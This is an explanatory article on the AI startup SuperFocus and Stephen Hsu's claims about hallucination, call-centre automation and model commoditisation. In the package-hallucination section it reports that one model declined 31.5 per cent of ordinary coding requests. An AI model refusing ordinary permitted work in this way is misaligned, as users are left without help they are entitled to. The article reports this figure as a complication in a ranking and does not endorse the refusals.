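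One test, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (May 2026), supports the prediction. It examined nearly 40,000 outputs from each of five models and counted how often they named software packages that do not exist. Such errors are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. The rate ranged from 3.63 per cent of package names for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. An earlier study had found 3.59 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024. The best result had therefore not improved in two years, and no model met Hsu's 99 per cent standard.

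Refusals complicate the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of outputs containing an invented package, 2.15 per cent, but it declined 31.5 per cent of the requests. Among the requests it answered, the share was about 3.1 per cent.

The task is narrow, two of the five models are small and cheap, and stronger models have come out since. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports fairly consistent improvement from one generation of models to the next. The package test still illustrates Hsu's reasoning. A model can only estimate whether a package name sounds right, while a program can check the official registry to see whether the package exists.

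A theoretical argument also supports him. Magesh and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated language model must hallucinate at a certain rate, whatever its size or the quality of its training data. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often things turn out to be true. The proof applies to what a model generates unaided, so it does not rule out a more reliable system that looks facts up or declines to answer.

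Looking facts up clearly helps. On the questions in the legal study, GPT-4 without any documents hallucinated 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for Westlaw's tool and 17 per cent for Lexis+ AI. Lexis+ AI's rate was about 60 per cent lower than GPT-4's, but getting from 43 per cent to 1 per cent would take a reduction of almost 98 per cent. So far, the evidence supports Hsu's doubts about models on their own better than his claim that an attached memory raises a system's accuracy above 99 per cent.

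The 99 per cent standard itself is a rule of thumb, and a little arithmetic shows what it assumes. Let a right answer be worth 1 to the business, a wrong answer cost *c*, and a transfer to a human be worth 0. If the AI has probability *p* of being right, it should answer only when:

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

A threshold of 99 per cent corresponds to *c* = 99, meaning that one wrong answer cancels the benefit of 99 right ones. For a question about opening hours, *c* might be 4, which gives a threshold of 80 per cent. Law firms bought Westlaw's tool even though it gave accurate answers less than half the time in the Stanford test, presumably because lawyers are supposed to read the cases before relying on them. An AI that can cancel a caller's flight without human supervision would need a threshold well above 99 per cent.

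## Customer-service products, business claims and outside reception

SuperFocus's first business products were assistants for employees. DBusiness lists three, which it calls "co-pilots". The insurance co-pilot explains and compares policies, the finance one summarises contracts, public filings and research reports, and the corporate-travel one turns the rules of airlines, hotels and car-rental firms into step-by-step instructions. An employee who uses a co-pilot can catch a bad answer before it reaches a customer.

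SuperFocus's AI customer-service agents talk to customers directly. The version Hsu showed to outsourcing companies in Manila in December 2023 drew its memory from the manuals those companies use to train their human staff. In *SuperFocus, AI, and Philippine Call Centers*, he compared AI to a tsunami heading for the Philippines and guessed it was closer to 600 feet high than six.

In *Diving Deeper into AI* (2024), a podcast interview by the accounting firm KPMG, Hsu explained why he thought support calls suited the technology. He said SuperFocus could build an AI that takes restaurant orders, but the gain would be small because tapping "large fries" on a phone app already works well. A customer whose television has stopped working may need ten steps of troubleshooting, which a menu of buttons doesn't handle well.

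Voice mattered for sales as well as for the product. In a Manifold episode from the summer of 2024, Hsu said the company knew that people in meetings "would freak out" if he opened his laptop and had a real conversation with it. He said call-centre executives were very impressed. A good demonstration may win the company a pilot without showing how accurate the product is.

### Customers, pilots and examples

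Most of the well-known companies Hsu mentions when he explains the product are only examples, though a casual listener could take them for customers. In his interview with Grammens, he used Delta and Motorola as illustrations, as he did Verizon.

| Company | What Hsu said | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, Delta, Motorola, Walmart, McDonald's | Each could use an AI of this kind | Examples only |
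| "Very big" call-centre companies, unnamed | They were in talks with SuperFocus in 2023 | Prospects |
| Travel-management company, unnamed | Its staff could look up booking procedures | Early project, 2023 |
| Companies in Manila, unnamed | They were "existing customers" in 2024 | Customers; use unknown |
| Smart-TV maker, unnamed | Its troubleshooting agent was "close to" deployment in 2024 | Advanced project |
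| Teleperformance | It showed the software at three lab openings in 2024 | Named partner; demonstrations |

SuperFocus's most significant partner is Teleperformance, one of the world's largest customer-support outsourcing companies. Hsu travelled to Singapore to show the software to its chief executive and chief technology officer. SuperFocus then took part in the opening of Teleperformance's AI labs in Seoul, Tokyo and Shanghai, where banks, electronics makers and department stores come to see new technology. The openings gave a very small company access to buyers it could hardly have reached alone. But Hsu is the only source for the partnership, and he did not say that Teleperformance had bought the software or used it on a client's calls.

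The television project sounds closer to real use. Hsu described it as probably the company's biggest project, an agent that can troubleshoot about 300 television models sold over more than 20 years, with faults ranging from lost Wi-Fi to a crashing Netflix app. He told KPMG that it was much better than even the 90th-percentile human agent. A few sentences later he made a much weaker claim, that SuperFocus had "more or less demonstrated" to the manufacturer that it beat the average worker. He did not say whether "better" meant more televisions fixed, shorter calls or fewer mistakes, and he has not said publicly whether the manufacturer deployed it.

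A project like this also shows why custom engineering has been hard to avoid. Somebody has to gather two decades of manuals, work out which instructions apply to which set, and test the result. Hsu said in 2024 that he often told his team that much of SuperFocus's work was "grindy" even though the original ideas were elegant. In 2025 the company was still designing and testing each system individually because, according to *The difference between early and late AI adopters*, a client never wants the AI to say the wrong thing to a loyal customer. A partner like Teleperformance could make selling easier, but each of its clients would still have its own products and policies.

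### Can agents take 80 to 90 per cent of calls?

Hsu's best-known business claim has changed over time from a share of jobs to a share of calls or tasks. In June 2024 he told KPMG that 90 per cent of the television maker's call-centre jobs could be "more or less automated now". The notes to the April 2025 interview, *The difference between early and late AI adopters*, refer to 80 to 90 per cent of calls. In the automated summary of the same interview, the figure is 80 to 90 per cent of typical tasks, such as changing or tracking an order.

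The share of calls an AI agent handles differs from the share of work it saves, because calls that are easy to automate tend to be short. Suppose a call centre gets 100 calls. Eighty-five are simple and take a human four minutes each, and the other 15 are difficult and take 20 minutes each. The simple calls use 340 minutes of labour and the difficult ones 300. An AI agent that handles every simple call perfectly does 85 per cent of the calls but only 53 per cent of the work.

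The claim about cost needs the same care. According to the summary, an AI agent can cut the cost of an interaction to between a tenth and a hundredth of the human cost. If *s* is the share of human working time that the AI takes over, and *r* is its cost relative to a human's for the same work, the call centre's new cost as a fraction of the old one is:

(1 − *s*) + *s* × *r*

With *s* at 0.53, the result is about 0.52 if the AI costs a tenth as much as a human and 0.48 if it costs a hundredth. The bill roughly halves either way, because most of the remaining cost is wages for the people who answer the difficult calls. The formula leaves out the cost of custom engineering and of calls that the AI starts but has to hand over to a human.

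Even so, halving the cost would be a huge change for the industry, but by Hsu's account it had hardly begun. In mid-2024 he said almost no company was using such agents at scale, deployments would start that summer, and progress would be "much slower than people think". The summary of the 2025 interview describes actual replacement of workers as "minuscule". Hsu's forecast of slow progress has been more accurate than his figures for what the technology could already do.

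In a Manifold episode on the state of AI in summer 2026, Hsu (2026) named software development as the area where AI companies had found they could replace some human labour. He said AI was writing perhaps 90 per cent or more of the code at AI labs and many software companies, and did not mention call centres.

### The study Hsu cited

When Grammens asked about the future of work, Hsu cited a study of about 5,000 call-centre workers, some of whom had access to ChatGPT. He said it found an efficiency gain of roughly 15 per cent, even though the AIs were "not specialized", unlike the ones SuperFocus built. He expected a gain of perhaps 30 per cent with better tools, which would mean a call centre needed a third fewer people.

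The study is *Generative AI at Work*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It came out as a working paper in 2023 and in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. Hsu described its size and main result correctly. In the published version, which covers 5,172 customer-support agents, those with the AI resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average.

Hsu was wrong about the tool in the study. It was a customer-support assistant that used a GPT model further trained on support conversations to suggest replies to the human agent during a chat. The company introduced it before ChatGPT existed. The error undermines Hsu's reasoning, because he expected a specialised tool to do much better than this one, which was already specialised.

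He also slightly overstates the staff cut. If each worker handles 30 per cent more issues, the same workload needs 1/1.3, or 77 per cent, of the staff, a cut of 23 per cent rather than a third. The measured gain of 15 per cent implies a cut of 13 per cent.

Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better with the assistant, while the best agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality. This fits Hsu's view that an AI can make a good agent's knowledge available to everyone. But a person still chose every reply, so the study can't show what happens when the AI talks to customers alone, as in the 80 to 90 per cent claim.

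The stakes are highest in the Philippines. Hsu put outsourced call-centre and office work at 8 per cent of the country's economy in 2023 and at about 10 per cent, or $40 billion, a year later. He described these jobs as the main route into the middle class in a country without much manufacturing, and said that losing half of them within five years would be a huge shock. He feared that many workers would not find other work, as blacksmiths did after the car arrived, but would be left without a job, as horses were.

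### Why companies have been slow

According to the summary of the 2025 interview, Hsu blamed slow adoption of the software largely on incentives. Middle and senior managers at outsourcing firms have built their careers on managing large numbers of people, a skill that is no longer needed if software replaces those people. He expected young companies to adopt agents first and large ones to fall behind.

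This is probably partly true. An outsourcing firm that bills for its workers' hours would also lose revenue if it automated their work, at least until it changed its contracts. But in 2024 Hsu described the owners of Philippine call-centre companies as very interested in working with firms like his, and he told KPMG that most companies protected their AI budgets even while laying people off. Managers would have to resist strongly to hold back owners who want the technology and have money for it.

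Customers may doubt that the products are reliable. Hsu himself gave this explanation in 2024, at least for products other than his own. He told KPMG that many companies take a model from OpenAI or another developer, perhaps fine-tune it, and know that it still isn't fully dependable. A vendor has an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that blames its customers' managers. The quick adoption he expects from start-ups wouldn't show which explanation is right, since start-ups have fewer entrenched managers but also fewer customers to lose and simpler systems to connect.

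Air Canada's experience shows why a manager might have good reason to hesitate to use a chatbot. In November 2022 a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada offered such fares but did not allow claims after travel, so it refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because of what its chatbot had told a customer. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also rejected the argument that the customer should have checked the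 correct policy on another page, which the chatbot had linked to, reasoning that customers have no way of knowing that one part of a website is more accurate than another.

The decision does not identify the chatbot's technology, so the error may not have been a language model's hallucination. An attached memory should prevent this kind of failure, because the right answer was already in the company's own documents. Based on the decision, a business that uses SuperFocus would probably be responsible for the AI's mistakes, whatever the vendor had promised about hallucination.

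Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Awards of that size would not outweigh large savings on labour. Suppose an AI saves C$4 a call over a million calls, gives a wrong answer in 1 per cent of them, and one wrong answer in 20 leads to a C$650 payment. The company would pay out C$325,000 and save C$4 million. The greater dangers are lost customers, bad publicity and the occasional mistake that costs far more than an airfare. A manager who approves the system may take the blame for all of these and receive little of the savings, so it can be sensible for the manager to be cautious even when automation would be profitable for the company.

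Investors still think reliability is worth paying for. Scaled Cognition, another start-up, raised $100 million for a model that it promises will not give wrong answers. TNW's *Scaled Cognition raises $100M to build AI that won’t hallucinate* warns that the model may join "a long line of tools that promised reliability and delivered improvement". The same doubt applies to SuperFocus, which now has at least one far richer competitor making the same promise.

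### Are models becoming a commodity?

Hsu made his broadest business prediction in the February 2023 episode of Manifold. He expected large models to become a commodity, and the few companies that could afford to train them to end up more like cloud-computing providers. Many venture capitalists then expected those companies to dominate the industry, but Hsu thought existing models already understood language well enough for most of the products he had in mind.

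Hsu also believed that AI developers had used most of the good text on the internet and would not find ten times more. He expected the best new source of data to be conversations between people and AI, which would belong to the companies whose applications served the public. He thought model builders without such an application would have to partner with those companies.

By 2026 customers had many models to choose from. Axios' *AI startup TrustedRouter raises $1.25 million* (2026) describes a service that sends each request to whichever model suits it at the best price, with more than 600 models from more than 81 providers. Hsu cited data from OpenRouter, a similar platform, showing that Chinese models accounted for most of the recent growth in use. He said one of these, GLM 5.2, was nearly as good as the best American models for software work and very cheap to run.

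Revenue has not shifted in the same way. Hsu noted that American models may cost five or ten times as much per token. If the two countries' models each handled half the tokens on a platform, the American companies would still collect between 83 and 91 per cent of the revenue. Anthropic raised $65 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, after its annualised revenue grew 500-fold in 28 months, according to *黃仁勳說的「Token經濟學」，如何把Anthropic推向兆元新創？* (劉, 2026). That growth and valuation are hard to reconcile with a commodity business. Hsu answers that investors may be overpaying. He suggested that OpenAI could be worth $300 billion instead of the trillion dollars reported for its planned share sale, though even $300 billion would be extraordinary for a supplier of an interchangeable product.

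Hsu's theory about data has held up less well. In 2026 he attributed much of the models' recent progress in mathematics and physics to expensive training examples that AI companies pay professors and other scientists to write. At least in those fields, they bought the data they needed without relying on companies like SuperFocus.

Others in customer service share Hsu's optimism about applications. In its summary of the interview with Cresta's chief executive, Sequoia Capital argues that lasting value lies with the companies closest to customers, which have the expertise and the connections to their clients' systems. As an investor, Sequoia has an interest in that outcome. Its argument is also incomplete, because an application company's rivals can use the same cheap models. Hsu told Grammens that he would always bet on "hungry startups" over the technical teams inside big companies, but that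 reasoning also favors Scaled Cognition, a start-up with $100 million.

### Press, reviews and company size

Most of the attention SuperFocus has received has come from friendly interviews with Hsu. These show what he claimed and when, but the hosts had not tested the product. KPMG's interviewer, an auditor, said accuracy was "super important" in her work and asked how it applied to a fast-growing start-up. Hsu described how an AI can answer questions from a company's FAQ, and she moved on without asking for figures.

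The written coverage is no more independent. DBusiness's profile relies on information from the company. Robinson's customer story, an advertisement for accounting software, is about how well SuperFocus keeps its books. The article dates from December 2023, although its title now includes the date October 2026, so its description of "a small team" may be outdated. Sheth's estimate that the accounts take him 30 minutes a month suggests that the business has fairly few transactions.

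SuperFocus has no reviews on G2, a site where business customers review software, so the site offers no customer opinions to compare with Hsu's. According to its G2 listing, the company has served customers since 2022 and its AIs have "surpassed expectations", but the listing doesn't specify whose expectations. The lack of reviews is weak evidence of failure, because a company with a few large clients may never collect reviews there.

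The business directory ZoomInfo estimates that SuperFocus has one to ten employees and revenue below $5 million. The staff estimate is consistent with the ten employees DBusiness lists and suggests that the company has not grown much, but ZoomInfo is unreliable on details. It lists an AI engineer as the top executive, although Sheth is the chief executive, and it rates activity around the company as "very low" while also reporting "exceptional interest".

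The April 2025 interview appears to be the last substantial public account of the business. Hsu's 50-minute episode from summer 2026 covers teams of AI agents, the price of using models and a documentary he is making. SuperFocus is mentioned only in the episode's accompanying biography.
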